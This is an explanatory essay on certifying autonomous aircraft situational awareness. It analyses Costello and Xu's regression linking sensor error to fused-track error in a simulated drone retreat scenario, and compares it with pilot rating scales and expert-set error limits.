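# How much situational awareness a machine needs before it makes safety-critical flight decisions

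## What does situational awareness mean for a machine that flies?

Situational awareness is the aviation term for an accurate grasp of what is happening around an aircraft and what is about to happen. Pilots need it because procedures don't cover many of their choices, and even a skilled pilot who misunderstands what is happening will tend to choose badly. Costello and Xu (2021) point out in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* that an autopilot can already fly nearly a whole flight, and can even land a fast jet on the pitching deck of an aircraft carrier. The pilot in command is still responsible. Safety assurance currently relies on the automation handing control to a human when there is a safety concern, as Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*,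 a report for NASA, but an aircraft with no pilot has nobody to take over.

So somebody has to decide in advance how good the machine's situational awareness must be before it may act alone. For pilots, the US Navy settles this largely by trust. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, contrasts the engineering review that clears a naval aircraft for flight with the qualification of a pilot, in which a commanding officer comes to trust the pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. He found no method for certifying an autonomous vehicle to make the same decisions.

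### Three levels and one landing

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, wrote the standard definition of situational awareness, which has three levels. Perception means picking up what is present "within a volume of time and space", comprehension means understanding what it signifies, and projection means working out what it will do in the near future. According to Costello and Xu, student naval aviators learn a rougher version, in which they diagnose what is happening and then predict what comes next. A student who manages this stays "ahead of the aircraft" instead of struggling to keep up with it.

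A pilot is flying an approach through cloud, with a crosswind from the left and another aircraft ahead on the same approach. The pilot perceives an altitude, an airspeed, a wind report from the tower and a needle that has drifted left of centre, which means that the runway's extended centreline lies to the left. Comprehension is connecting the needle to the wind report and understanding that the wind is pushing the aircraft to the right because the pilot has not turned far enough into it. Projection is predicting that in half a minute the aircraft will come out of the cloud to the right of the runway, too low to correct comfortably, and that the aircraft ahead may not have cleared the runway by then. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), which works through the same levels for an air traffic controller, calls accurate projection the hallmark of a skilled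 expert. It also describes a loop, in which the pilot's correction changes the situation and the pilot has to start again with perception.

Software can go through the same stages. For perception, it has a satellite receiver, inertial sensors, a radio altimeter, a camera, and the position reports that other aircraft broadcast by radio (ADS-B). Something like comprehension happens when the software labels a pale strip in the camera image as the intended runway rather than the taxiway beside it, or assigns a series of broadcasts to the aircraft ahead. These labels improve as the aircraft gets closer. In the helicopter flight tests that Costello analysed, the software's map of a landing zone grew clearer from 410 to 220 to 116 metres out, but less time remained to use it.

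Engineers have built projection for this phase of flight, although it might seem the level where a machine is weakest. *Artificial situation awareness for increased autonomy of unmanned aerial systems* (McAree and Chen, 2012) describes a method for projecting where other aircraft bound for the same airfield will go. The method assumes that traffic follows a known route imperfectly. It therefore measures each aircraft's position along and across the curving route, which keeps the shape of the uncertainty realistic around bends, and treats the start of a turn as a separate event. This takes more computation but can predict significantly better. The method also depends on the airfield having a standard route and on traffic broadcasting its position, so a glider without a transmitter would not appear in the projection.

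### Own state and surroundings

A pilot who knows the surrounding sky perfectly can still run out of fuel, so situational awareness has to include the aircraft's own state. *Quantifying situation awareness for small unmanned aircraft* (McAree, Aitken and Veres, 2018) splits awareness into four elements. Two cover the aircraft's own state: its internal condition (battery, planned mission, and health of sensors and controls) and its position. The other two cover its surroundings in the air (traffic, airspace restrictions and weather) and on the ground (fixed obstacles, moving obstacles and restrictions).

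The elements depend on one another, which is easy to miss when they are treated as a checklist. If a small drone flies out of its operator's sight and sends back everything it measures by radio, both the drone and the operator appear to have information on all four elements. But if satellite positioning fails, both lose the drone's position, because the operator has no separate source for it. An operator who could see the drone would still know where it was. The broadcast system for traffic also needs satellite positioning, so the same fault can affect information about the surroundings as well as the drone's own state.

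McAree and colleagues replace the checklist with probabilities. For any one element,

Situational awareness is lost if the vehicle loses it, or if the vehicle has it but the operator loses it. The operator's probability of losing it is calculated separately for when the link is working and when it is down, so P(loss) = P(vehicle loses awareness) + P(vehicle has awareness) × [P(operator loses awareness | link working) × P(link working) + P(operator loses awareness | link down) × P(link down)].

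In an invented example, the drone loses its position on 1 flight in 100, the radio link fails on 5 in 100, and an operator with a working link misreads the position on 2 in 100. Beyond visual range, an operator with no link has lost the drone, so the formula counts the position as lost on about 8 flights in 100. If the operator can see the drone and misjudges its position only 3 times in 100 without the link, the total falls to about 3 in 100. Most of the difference comes from the link and hardly any from the drone's own sensors. The formula is stricter than the checklist in one respect, because it counts an element as lost when either the drone or the operator loses it, while the checklist requires only one of them to have it.

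McAree and colleagues say a machine has an element of situational awareness when its information about that element is accurate within stated limits. For example, its estimate of a position might have to be within 5 metres sideways and 20 feet vertically of the true one. They do not set the limits themselves, because these depend on the system and the operation.

### Being accurate and knowing how accurate

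To decide safely, an aircraft needs both an accurate picture of its surroundings and a realistic estimate of how wrong that picture might be. Suppose two aircraft each place a hill 300 metres from its true position. The one with an error estimate of 400 metres stays well clear of the hill, while the one with an estimate of 10 metres flies close and could hit it.

People are also poor at judging their own awareness. Costello and Xu remark that pilots know exactly how much awareness they have only when they realise they have none, and that a pilot whose awareness is low may not know it. A pilot who suspects a problem can cross-check instruments, and flight training teaches pilots when to doubt their own perception. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of several kinds of awareness in AI systems, rates autonomous vehicles high on situational awareness but "No" on metacognition, meaning awareness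 of one's own thinking. That rating is probably too coarse for aircraft, because ordinary navigation software continuously estimates its own error. Whether anyone should believe that estimate depends on the system's integrity, which is how far it can be trusted to warn in time when its information is unfit for use.

Engineers usually describe a sensor's accuracy with a standard deviation, written σ, which measures how widely repeated readings scatter around the true value. If the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve, as Costello and Xu assume, about two thirds of the readings fall within one σ of the true value and about 95 per cent within two. A radar measures another aircraft's azimuth (its direction left or right), its elevation (up or down) and its range. An error in angle causes a position error that grows with distance. One degree amounts to roughly 650 metres at 20 nautical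 miles and half that at 10, so the same sensor locates the other aircraft more accurately as it approaches, although the error in range doesn't shrink in this way.

Aircraft often carry more than one sensor, and software combines their readings into a fused track, a single estimate of the other aircraft's position and motion. The simplest method is a weighted average that favours the sensor with the smaller σ. Two independent sensors with a σ of one degree each give a combined σ of about 0.7 degrees. A fuller method, such as the one in Costello and Xu's simulation, also uses measured velocity and past detections to predict where the aircraft should be now, so the estimate improves the longer the sensors track the aircraft. The error distance is the distance between the fused track and the real aircraft.

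Averaging reduces random scatter but does not correct errors that both sensors share. If both sit on a mounting that is misaligned by two degrees, the fused track will be smooth but off by two degrees. The value of σ also does not account for an aircraft that neither sensor detects, or for a flock of birds that the software tracks as an aircraft.

### Acting needlessly and acting too late

An error in the aircraft's picture of its surroundings matters once it changes what the aircraft does. In Costello and Xu's example, an unarmed drone watches the ground on behalf of troops below and must leave when a hostile aircraft comes within a set distance. If the fused track places the threat too close, the drone leaves early and the troops lose support they were counting on. If the track places the threat too far away, the drone leaves late, perhaps after the hostile aircraft can attack it.

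A designer who moves the decision range outward makes late departures rarer but needless ones more common. Only a smaller error distance reduces both. More caution is therefore not a complete answer to poor awareness, because a needless manoeuvre can also harm people, for example when troops depend on a drone or an airliner is short of fuel.

### The decision height

Civil aviation has long had a rule for this problem. On an instrument approach, the pilot follows radio guidance down through cloud to a published height, called the decision height. At that height, the pilot continues to land only if they can see enough to do so, and otherwise climbs away. Pilots call this climb a missed approach or a go-around.

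In the US, section 91.175 of the federal aviation regulations, *Takeoff and landing under IFR* (instrument flight rules; eCFR, current to 13 August 2026), allows a civil pilot to continue below the decision height only if three conditions are met. The aircraft must be continuously in a position to land with a normal descent and normal manoeuvres, the flight visibility must meet the published minimum, and at least one item from a list of ten must be "distinctly visible and identifiable". The list includes the threshold, its markings, its lights and the runway itself. For the most demanding low-visibility approaches, Category II and III, the regulator specifies any visual references separately. If the conditions fail at the decision height, or at any point from there to touchdown, the pilot must go around immediately.

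Seeing the approach lights, also on the list, is enough to continue below the decision height, but not below 100 feet above the touchdown zone unless the pilot can also see certain red lights. At that point, the same view that was enough a few seconds earlier no longer is. Whether a pilot is aware of enough therefore depends on the next decision, not on how much the pilot knows in general. A pilot who knows the weather, the traffic and the state of every system still goes around if the runway isn't in sight, while a pilot who can see it may land with only a hazy idea of the traffic ten miles behind.

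The rule also determines in advance what happens when awareness falls short, so the pilot doesn't have to decide at 200 feet. It is designed to err towards unnecessary go-arounds, which use extra time and fuel, rather than late ones.

It is more than a checklist, though. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also tells pilots in its guidance to go around if they determine that a safe approach or landing is not possible, which allows for factors the list omits. Even "identifiable" requires some judgement. A pilot recognises a threshold as that of the intended runway, whereas an image classifier produces a score, perhaps 0.93, and somebody has to decide whether that is high enough to count as identifiable.

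### Why tests for pilots don't carry over

Researchers have spent decades measuring pilots' awareness. In one common method, they freeze a flight simulation and question the pilot about the situation. In another, they ask questions after the mission. Costello and Xu object that neither method lets pilots rate their awareness in real time, when a lack of it would matter.

McAree and colleagues argue that these methods assess individuals qualitatively and produce numbers only across a population, while an artificial system needs a quantitative assessment from the start. An engineer can read the software's estimate of another aircraft's position directly from memory, without freezing the test to ask, but needs an independent record of where the aircraft really was to check that estimate. Testing twenty copies of one program doesn't provide a sample of twenty, as testing twenty pilots would,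 so testers have to vary the weather, the traffic and the sensor faults instead. A pilot who gives the right answer can normally act on it, but a program may hold the right position in one module while the module that picks the manoeuvre never reads it.

A more philosophical objection is that software has no comprehension to measure, because it labels and computes without grasping what a runway is. Engineers usually set this question aside and test how the system's picture of its situation affects its decisions. On this view, whether the software understands anything makes no difference to passengers if the aircraft lands and goes around when it should. *AI Awareness* similarly treats comprehension in functional terms, as the integration of information.

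A demonstration of an autonomous UH-1 helicopter, which Costello and Xu describe, gives the reply some support. The safety pilot twice had to take control because the aircraft was flying too close to trees. The team then made the helicopter wait before moving off, so that its processors had longer to build a map, and saw no further trouble with its path planning. Costello and Xu take this as a hint that sensor degradation and awareness are linked, which seems a stretch, since the remedy was more processing time, not better sensors. But the fix does suggest that engineers could find and correct the fault without settling what the machine understood.

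In Costello's landing tests, the autonomous system could complete its task under controlled conditions but not in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would rely on judgement. Testing a system's decisions covers only the situations that the testers thought to include. In other situations, it is still reasonable to doubt that the software understands anything.

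## Can enough awareness be written as a test on sensor error?

Aircraft designers find it much easier to meet a numerical requirement than to satisfy a judgement. In the 1920s and 1930s, most of them assumed that an aeroplane's handling couldn't be specified because it was a matter of pilots' opinion. By the 1940s they had a specification that, among other things, put an upper limit on the stick-force gradient, a measure of how sharply the force on the control stick changes. A designer could calculate this gradient and a test pilot could check it. Costello and Xu tell this history because they want to write a similar specification for situational awareness.

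The proposed measure of situational awareness is sensor error. If the error in an aircraft's sensors predicts how inaccurate its picture of the situation will be, and experienced people can say how much inaccuracy is too much for a particular decision, a computer could test in flight whether the sensor error is low enough. Each test would apply to a single decision, as decision height does for landing.

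### Two ranges around one drone

In their experiment, the unarmed surveillance drone from the previous section holds its position over hostile territory. They call it the Bucket Fighter, presumably after Costello, whose nickname is "Bucket" according to a May 2021 University of Maryland news story.

The drone has two decision ranges. When a threat aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles (about 37 kilometres), the retreat range, the drone must withdraw while continuing its work as far as it can, and it may return to its station once the threat has gone. The military code word for this manoeuvre is RETROGRADE. At 10 nautical miles the drone must leave to save itself, under the code word SCRAM, and it may not come back. The troops lose some of their coverage if the drone retreats unnecessarily, and all of it if the drone escapes unnecessarily. Costello and Xu chose both distances for the sake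 of the scenario.

The researchers had no truly autonomous aircraft to test, so they used AFSIM, a combat simulation program that Boeing developed and the US Air Force Research Laboratory now manages. In the simulation, the drone and the threat aircraft both fly at 20,000 feet. The threat starts 60 nautical miles west of the drone and flies straight at it at 300 knots, reaching the retreat range after eight minutes and the escape range two minutes later.

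The simulated drone has only a radar and an infrared sensor, which picks up the threat's heat, whereas a human pilot in this position would also be listening to other aircraft on the radio. Both sensors cover every direction and never lose the threat. Costello and Xu deliberately simplified the scenario so that only the size of the sensors' errors could degrade the drone's picture of the situation.

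### Six settings and 729 runs

The two sensors each have errors in azimuth, elevation and range, for a total of six errors. Costello and Xu set σ for each error to 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the two angles and in nautical miles for range. They ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations, changing the settings by hand. In each run they recorded the error distance when the threat reached 20 nautical miles and again at 10.

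These sensor errors are very large: five degrees at 20 nautical miles is more than 3 kilometres, and 5 nautical miles of range error is more than 9 kilometres. The fused track was far more accurate than either sensor's raw readings because the software could use two sensors and eight to ten minutes of earlier detections. With all six settings at 5, the track was only 516 metres from the threat at the retreat range and 384 metres at the escape range. Costello accepts in his dissertation that range errors above 5 nautical miles would be highly unlikely in an aircraft in service. The experiment therefore tests very poor sensors, which is a reasonable way to look for the point where awareness becomes inadequate, but we can learn little from it about sensors that are only slightly off.

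### The two equations

Costello and Xu then used multiple regression, which finds the weight for each setting that brings a simple formula as close as possible to all the results together. Let a, e and r stand for the σ in azimuth, elevation and range, with the subscript 1 for the infrared sensor and 2 for the radar. The predicted error distances in metres, E₂₀ at 20 nautical miles and E₁₀ at 10, are

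E₂₀ = −528.337 + 57.427a₁ + 54.105e₁ + 4.653r₁ + 54.649a₂ + 61.384e₂ − 10.208r₂

E₁₀ = −441.693 + 49.665a₁ + 46.854e₁ − 4.607r₁ + 47.578a₂ + 53.085e₂ − 15.638r₂

One more degree of elevation error in the radar adds about 61 metres to the predicted error at the retreat range. The four angle settings have similar weights and account for nearly all of the settings' effect on the prediction. The four range settings have small weights, three of them negative.

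The fit looks good by the usual measures. The adjusted R², the share of the variation in error distance that the six settings explain, is 0.822 at 20 nautical miles and 0.818 at 10. Costello and Xu cite a rule of thumb under which 0.75 is substantial. All twelve weights are statistically significant. Costello and Xu also compared the formulas with new simulation runs of 25 random combinations of settings, each a whole number from 3 to 7. The formulas were off by an average of 6.2 per cent at 20 nautical miles and 9.3 per cent at 10.

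### From a prediction to a permission

Four senior naval officers with long experience of such retreats and escapes supplied the missing piece, an opinion on how much error is acceptable. With their help, Costello and Xu settled on 800 metres at the retreat range and 400 at the escape range. Because the formulas missed by less than 10 per cent on average, they lowered both limits to leave room for a 10 per cent miss. The drone's awareness is then sufficient

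for the retreat decision when E₂₀ < 727

for the escape decision when E₁₀ < 363

Take a drone with all six settings at 5. The weights in the first equation add up to 222.010 and those in the second to 176.937, so

E₂₀ = −528.337 + 5 × 222.010 ≈ 582 metres

E₁₀ = −441.693 + 5 × 176.937 ≈ 443 metres

The drone passes the first test, so it has enough awareness to decide on a retreat that it can undo. Two minutes later it fails the second test, which means it lacks the awareness to decide on an irreversible escape. If all six settings rise together, the drone fails the retreat test at a σ of about 5.65 and the escape test at about 4.55.

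The escape test is stricter because the limit halves as the threat closes from 20 nautical miles to 10, but the error falls by less. In the run with every setting at 5, it fell by only about a quarter. It makes sense to require better evidence for the escape because it is irreversible, though it is also the more urgent of the two decisions. The inequalities only classify the drone's awareness as sufficient or insufficient. They don't determine what the drone should do if its awareness is insufficient when a threat is 10 nautical miles away.

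At 300 knots the threat covers about 154 metres a second, so if the whole error lies along the line of approach, the 800-metre limit equals about 5.2 seconds of flight and the 400-metre limit about 2.6. A drone with an 800-metre error would turn for home about five seconds early or late. If the threat flew twice as fast, the same errors would equal half as much time.

### How the test does on its own data

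Costello and Xu report how far the predictions missed, but a certification official would probably care more about how often the test gives the wrong answer. For the retreat decision, it gave the right answer in all 25 of their check runs. The drone passed in the 22 runs where the simulated error was under 800 metres and failed in the three where it was over. For the escape decision, the drone passed in eight runs, and the error was under 400 metres in all eight. It failed in the other 17, but in seven of those the error was also within the officers' 400-metre limit. The all-5 drone also failed despite being within the limit, because the formula put its error at the escape range at 443 metres when the simulated error was 384.

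On these runs the test looks safe and rather too strict. But the 10 per cent margin is less solid than it looks because it is based on an average. Single predictions missed by up to 20 per cent at the retreat range and 30 per cent at the escape range. Every miss above 10 per cent overestimated the error, and the worst underestimate was about 8.6 per cent, so in this sample the margin covered all the underestimates, which are the dangerous misses. Costello attributes the misses above 20 per cent to range errors greater than 5 nautical miles, but that explains only one of the two. In the other, the range errors were 4 and 3 nautical miles.

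The sample is also small, and most of it sits in the middle of the region, where the formulas tend to overestimate the error. With all settings equal, the simulated error at 20 nautical miles was 165 metres at a σ of 3, 516 at 5 and 1,058 at 7. The formula gives 138, 582 and 1,026. The real relationship curves upwards, so a straight line is too high in the middle and too low at both ends. For perfect sensors the formula predicts an error of minus 528 metres, although Costello and Xu assume that the fused track would then match reality. It gives negative distances whenever all six settings are below about 2.4, or below about 2.5 at the escape range. They reasonably confined their checks to values from 3 to 7, but a drone with healthy sensors would mostly operate outside that region.

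Costello's dissertation lists the results of all 729 runs, and applying the two inequalities to them gives less reassuring results than the 25 checks. For the run with every setting at 3 except the radar's elevation and range errors, which are at 7, the table lists an error of 1,097 metres, while the runs on either side of it in the design are below 300. This looks like a typing error, and there seem to be a few others. Without that run, the drone passes the retreat test in 583 runs, and in 12 of them (about 2 per cent) the simulated error was above 800 metres. It passes the escape test in 233, and in 20 of those (about 9 per cent) the error was above 400. In the worst escape case, the predicted error was 319 metres and the simulated error was 535. Costello and Xu fitted the formulas to these same runs, so the formulas should do well on them.

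### Why a worse radar seems to help

The negative weight on the radar's range error is suspicious because it implies that the drone's picture improves as its radar gets worse at measuring range, which makes no physical sense. For example, a drone with all six settings at 4.6 has a predicted error of 372 metres at the escape range and fails. If only the radar's range error then grows, from 4.6 to 5.3 nautical miles, the predicted error drops to 361 metres and the drone passes.

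Costello and Xu don't explain the sign, but the full set of runs suggests a cause. Each run below pairs a sensor that measures direction (azimuth and elevation) well with one that measures it poorly, and only the range errors differ.

| Infrared sensor: σ in direction and range | Radar: σ in direction and range | Predicted error at 20 nautical miles | Simulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°, 3 nautical miles | 7°, 3 nautical miles | 602 m | 625 m |
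| 3°, 3 nautical miles | 7°, 7 nautical miles | 561 m | 278 m |
| 3°, 7 nautical miles | 7°, 3 nautical miles | 620 m | 968 m |
| 7°, 3 nautical miles | 3°, 3 nautical miles | 584 m | 614 m |
| 7°, 7 nautical miles | 3°, 3 nautical miles | 602 m | 327 m |
| 7°, 3 nautical miles | 3°, 7 nautical miles | 543 m | 893 m |

The predictions barely change, but the simulated errors differ by a factor of more than three, most likely because the fusion software gives more weight to the sensor with the smaller overall error. When the sensor that is poor at direction also becomes poor at range, the software gives it little weight, and the fused track improves. When the sensor that is good at direction becomes poor at range, the software relies more on the other sensor, and the track gets much worse. So a larger range error can help or hurt, depending on that sensor's other errors and on the other sensor.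 A formula that only adds six separate contributions can only average these two effects, and here the average was slightly negative.

The odd sign in the equation matters because the formula is at its worst in the third row, which is close to the most ordinary pairing of sensors. An infrared sensor receives heat passively and usually measures direction better than range, while a radar times the echoes of its own pulses and usually measures range better than direction. In that row, the drone passes the retreat test with a predicted error of 620 metres, but the fused track is off by nearly a kilometre.

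The problem can be fixed simply because Costello and Xu ran every combination of settings. Their data would support a formula with extra terms for how the settings interact, or a table in which the drone looks up the nearest run. The problem comes more from the choice of a straight-line formula than from the idea of a test on sensor error.

### One sequence of luck

A better formula would still be limited by the data. A real sensor's errors vary at random, and the simulation imitates this by drawing a number from the normal curve for each error on every sweep and multiplying it by σ. Costello and Xu kept these draws the same from run to run. If the draw for the infrared azimuth at 20 nautical miles was 0.73, the reading was off by 2.2 degrees in every run with a σ of 3 and by 5.1 degrees in every run with a σ of 7, always in the same direction.

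Using the same random sequence in every run ensures that any difference between two results comes from the settings, and it lets others repeat a run exactly. But it also means that all 729 runs use scaled versions of the same random errors. Another sequence might have put the track closer to the threat or further away at the two moments that mattered, and the data can't show by how much.

It also makes the significance tests mostly meaningless. Some of the p-values (the probability of finding so large a weight if the setting had no effect) have more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point. The p-values are calculated as if whatever the formula fails to explain were random scatter, but there was none here, because running the same settings again would give the same number. The unexplained 18 per cent is mostly the formula's failure to fit the curve and the combinations.

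A commander would want to know how often a drone with these sensors will misplace a threat by more than 400 metres. In an invented example, certain settings produce an average error of 360 metres at the escape range, with a standard deviation of 80 metres between encounters. The drone would pass under a formula that predicted the average correctly, even though its track would be more than 400 metres from the threat in about three encounters out of ten.

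Costello and Xu acknowledge this limitation and propose Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats each combination many times with new random draws. They expect it to give a more accurate equation. It would also give a spread of results for each combination, so the limit could be expressed as a probability.

### What error distance leaves out

Whether the threat has reached 20 nautical miles depends on its range, but the error distance counts errors in every direction equally. If the fused track places the threat 800 metres too far away along the line of approach, the drone retreats about five seconds late. An 800-metre error to one side changes the measured range by only about 9 metres, so the drone retreats at practically the right moment. The officers' limit treats both tracks the same because their error distances are equal.

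So it is a little strange that the formulas depend almost entirely on errors in direction. Those errors may have affected the range of the fused track, or the drone's range estimate may have been fairly accurate throughout while its estimate of the threat's position was off to one side. The published tables give only the length of each error, so they don't show which happened. Direction does matter when a drone has to choose which way to flee, but that is a different decision and would need its own limit.

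The missing direction also weakens an argument in Costello's dissertation. He says the large overestimates are on the safe side because they would make the drone leave before the threat reached the decision range. But overestimating the error makes the drone fail the test without making the threat appear any closer, and whether failing is safe depends on what the drone does next.

Other gaps come from the scenario. The fused track improves with tracking time, and in every run the sensors had followed the threat for eight minutes before the first decision. If a threat came out from behind a mountain 25 nautical miles away, they would have one minute. The formulas don't include tracking time, so the drone would get the same result in both cases, though it would probably deserve a worse one in the second. The formulas also don't account for a failed radar, a second threat, or an aircraft that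 neither sensor has detected. An undetected aircraft has no track, so there is no error distance to limit.

### Who tells the drone its σ?

Costello and Xu set each σ themselves, so they knew it exactly. A drone in flight would need another source for these values. The manufacturer's figures describe a sensor in good condition, so they are unsuitable for a test of degraded sensors. Onboard software can estimate the error from the readings, but *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) warns that filters, the programs that combine successive readings into one estimate, may diverge from the truth or become overconfident, which makes their error bounds unreliable.

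A small mistake is enough to make the drone pass when it should fail. If it believes that all six of its settings are 4.5, the predicted error at the escape range is about 354 metres and it passes. If they are really 5, the prediction should have been 443 metres and it should have failed. The mistake is also most likely when the test is most needed. In the University of Maryland story, Costello gives the example of a dust storm clouding the sensors, and describes the effect on an autonomous aircraft's decisions as "garbage in, garbage out". If the storm made the readings worse without changing the drone's estimate of σ, the test's input would be wrong too.

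This is probably the most serious objection to using the inequalities in flight, but it is a weaker objection to using them on the ground. A designer could treat them as a specification and require sensors whose measured σ stays below the limit in all the conditions the drone is meant to fly in, much as earlier designers worked to a limit on the stick-force gradient. Costello and Xu have both uses in mind. They want to give designers and certification officials a number, and Costello also suggests programming the point at which awareness fails into the clearance envelope, the set of conditions within which the aircraft may act autonomously.

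### Later attempts

*Refining autonomous vehicle situational awareness due to varying sensor error* describes the Monte Carlo simulation, a larger set of runs in the same simulation environment with random sensor errors. The relationship between each sensor's error and the error of the fused track was again statistically significant. But the new equations could not provide adequate awareness for sound aeronautical decisions, the opposite of what Costello and Xu had concluded from the fixed draws.

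The two findings are compatible because a relationship can be beyond doubt across thousands of runs and still be too loose to rely on in a single encounter. Tall parents tend to have tall children, for example, but you can't work out a child's exact height from the parents' heights. The 2021 equations already showed some of this looseness with luck held constant, so it isn't surprising that they looked worse once luck could vary. The result is strong evidence against these particular inequalities but weaker evidence against the general approach, since a formula that allowed for how the sensors' errors act together, or a limit stated as a probability, might do better.

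Costello and Xu also proposed establishing the relationship through flight tests on a mature system. This would be difficult. The testers would need an independent record of the other aircraft's position, accurate to much better than 400 metres, and a way to degrade the sensors by known amounts in flight. They would also have to repeat each approach often enough to measure the spread, and even ten approaches for each of the 729 combinations would total more than 7,000. They would have to fly a small selection and rely on a simulation for the rest, so the flights would mainly test whether the simulation was accurate enough to rely on. Xu told the University of Maryland that academics often settle for "toy problems", whose findings hold only under idealised conditions. She was praising Costello for bringing practical knowledge to the subject, but a case with one drone, one threat and two sensors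 that never lose track of the threat is still close to a toy problem.

Costello, Jaramillo Cienfuegos and Xu (2024), in *Using Sensor Errors to Define Autonomous System Situational Awareness*, again start from a hypothetical scenario. They list things that engineers still need before they can field aircraft without human oversight, including a method for evaluating whether a system has established its situational awareness.

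## Whose judgement sets the acceptable error?

The limits of 800 and 400 metres in the drone test came from the opinion of four naval officers, not from a calculation. If the officers had preferred 600 and 300, the drone with all six settings at 5 would have failed both tests instead of one. Costello and Xu think opinion can support a limit like this because engineers in flight testing have long turned pilots' views of an aircraft into numbers that a designer can work to.

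### From a pilot's opinion to a specification

According to Costello and Xu, handling went from a matter of opinion to a specification in two steps. First, a standard rating scale made pilots' opinions repeatable. Then engineers tied the ratings to measurable properties of the aircraft and set limits on those properties. Costello and Xu argue that engineers can do the same for awareness, which is also a matter of opinion.

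George Cooper, a NASA test pilot, and Robert Harper, an engineering test pilot at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the rating scale. In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969), they sought to make pilots' opinions comparable. According to Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight*, pilots unconsciously judge an aircraft against the others they have flown. The same trainer may feel twitchy to a pilot used to heavy transports and sluggish to an aerobatic pilot.

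The scale runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A pilot flies a defined task, such as holding an altitude to within 100 feet, and then answers up to three questions in order. If the pilot could not keep control, the rating is 10. If the pilot kept control but could not do the task adequately with a tolerable workload, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If the task went adequately but the aircraft needs improvement, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. A satisfactory aircraft gets 1, 2 or 3. Within each group of three, the pilot chooses mainly by how hard they had to work to make up for the aircraft's faults. The numbers are ranks rather than measurements, so an aircraft that one pilot rates 2 and another rates 8 doesn't handle like a 5.

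The US military specification groups the ratings into four levels at the same boundaries and links the levels to the aircraft's physical behaviour. One of its charts shows which combinations of characteristics belong to each level for the short-period motion, the quick nodding of the nose after a disturbance. A designer can calculate these characteristics before anyone flies the aircraft.

The historical order was slightly different from the argument's, though, because the specifications of the 1940s came more than twenty years before Cooper and Harper's report. Engineers were already writing limits based only on less disciplined opinions. This helps Costello and Xu's case a little, because a rough limit from four officers could be a similar start.

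### Rating an automatic landing

The Navy adapted the scale for automatic carrier landings, in which the pilot couples the aircraft to the ship's guidance and lands without touching the controls. Test pilots rate their confidence in the system instead of the feel of the aircraft, and the Navy certifies the system only if it gets a rating of 3 or lower. The team testing the autonomous UH-1 helicopter later used this scale. The two flights on which the safety pilot took over near trees got ratings of 5 and 6, so both would have failed the carrier standard.

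This is the closest precedent for rating a drone's awareness, since pilots are judging how well a machine does a pilot's job. But Costello describes a physical requirement that the Navy uses alongside the rating: testers must show with 95 per cent confidence that the average point where the aircraft's hook touches the deck is within 15 feet of the ideal point. The deck has four arresting wires about 50 feet apart, and the ideal point is halfway between the second and the third. An aircraft that touches down 15 feet from it is still between those two wires. An outsider can therefore see why 15 feet is a reasonable limit and 40 would not be, but it is much harder to see why 800 metres is reasonable and 1,200 is not.

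The Navy also repeats the carrier certification every 24 months, and the pilot must still guard the controls during the landing. Except in extreme circumstances, only pilots who have completed at least one six-month deployment may use the automatic mode, because a newer pilot might not recognise an unsafe approach. A rating of 3 is therefore good enough for a system with an experienced pilot ready to take over, but it may not be for an aircraft with nobody on board.

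### Four officers and two distances

Costello and Xu don't report what they asked the four officers, whether the officers answered separately or together, or whether they agreed. They write that they settled on the limits "based on this output", meaning the simulation results, as well as on the officers' opinion. People who have already seen what a system can achieve may unconsciously favour a limit it can meet.

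Agreement matters because very different panels can produce the same average. Suppose four officers would accept errors of 780, 790, 810 and 820 metres. A designer could use their average of 800 with some confidence. Four others might say 300, 500, 900 and 1,500, which also averages 800, but two of them think a drone with an 800-metre error is unfit to decide. Even trained test pilots' ratings vary, and NASA studied this variation. For *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, Taylor and Iliff collected ratings of a wide range of simplified aircraft characteristics in a simulator, partly to predict how much the ratings would vary.

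I'd be wrong to treat the officers' experience as worthless, but it is experience of a different quantity.

Test pilots rate handling they have just felt, but a pilot does not feel an 800-metre error in another aircraft's track. The pilot sees where the display puts that aircraft and learns its true position later, if at all. The officers know from experience what happens when an aircraft leaves too early or too late, and they somehow had to convert that knowledge into metres of track error.

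Costello and Xu handled expert opinion more carefully in a companion paper on choosing a landing site for a large helicopter, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*. They held several interview sessions with senior officers who qualify helicopter pilots, and followed junior pilots through the qualification process. They wrote a protocol for the landing decision and took it back to the four officers, who all agreed that it adequately modelled a qualified pilot's behaviour, provided its assumptions held. These officers had helped to write the requirements, so their agreement shows mainly that the researchers had understood them correctly.

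A similar effort could provide better evidence for the drone's limits. Officers could watch simulated encounters in which the track was off by an amount known only to the researchers, and rate each of the drone's decisions. The researchers could then see how large the error gets before the ratings turn bad, and how much the officers differ.

### Starting from the harm

Engineers can also set a limit by deciding how often they will tolerate a bad outcome and working back to the error that would cause it. Suppose the drone survives if it leaves no more than 1,000 metres late, and its commander will tolerate a later departure in 1 escape out of 1,000. If the track's range errors are normally distributed around zero, about 1 in 1,000 will be more than 3.1 standard deviations on the late side. The standard deviation can then be at most 1,000 ÷ 3.1, or about 320 metres.

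A commander who tolerated 1 late escape in 100 could allow a σ of about 430 metres. Making the target ten times looser permits only a third more error, while doubling the distance by which the drone can safely be late permits twice as much. The permitted error therefore depends mainly on how late is too late, which experienced officers are well placed to judge. The calculation relies on the normal curve, and real sensors may produce large errors more often than the curve predicts.

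Civil certification guidance already sets tolerable failure rates, with lower rates for more severe failures. For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, a "major" failure must occur less than once in 10,000 flight hours and a "hazardous" one less than once in 100,000. In the FAA-sponsored report *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) apply this approach to a system that takes control and pulls the aircraft away from the ground. They adapt most of their figures from FAA guidance on systems that prevent collisions between aircraft.

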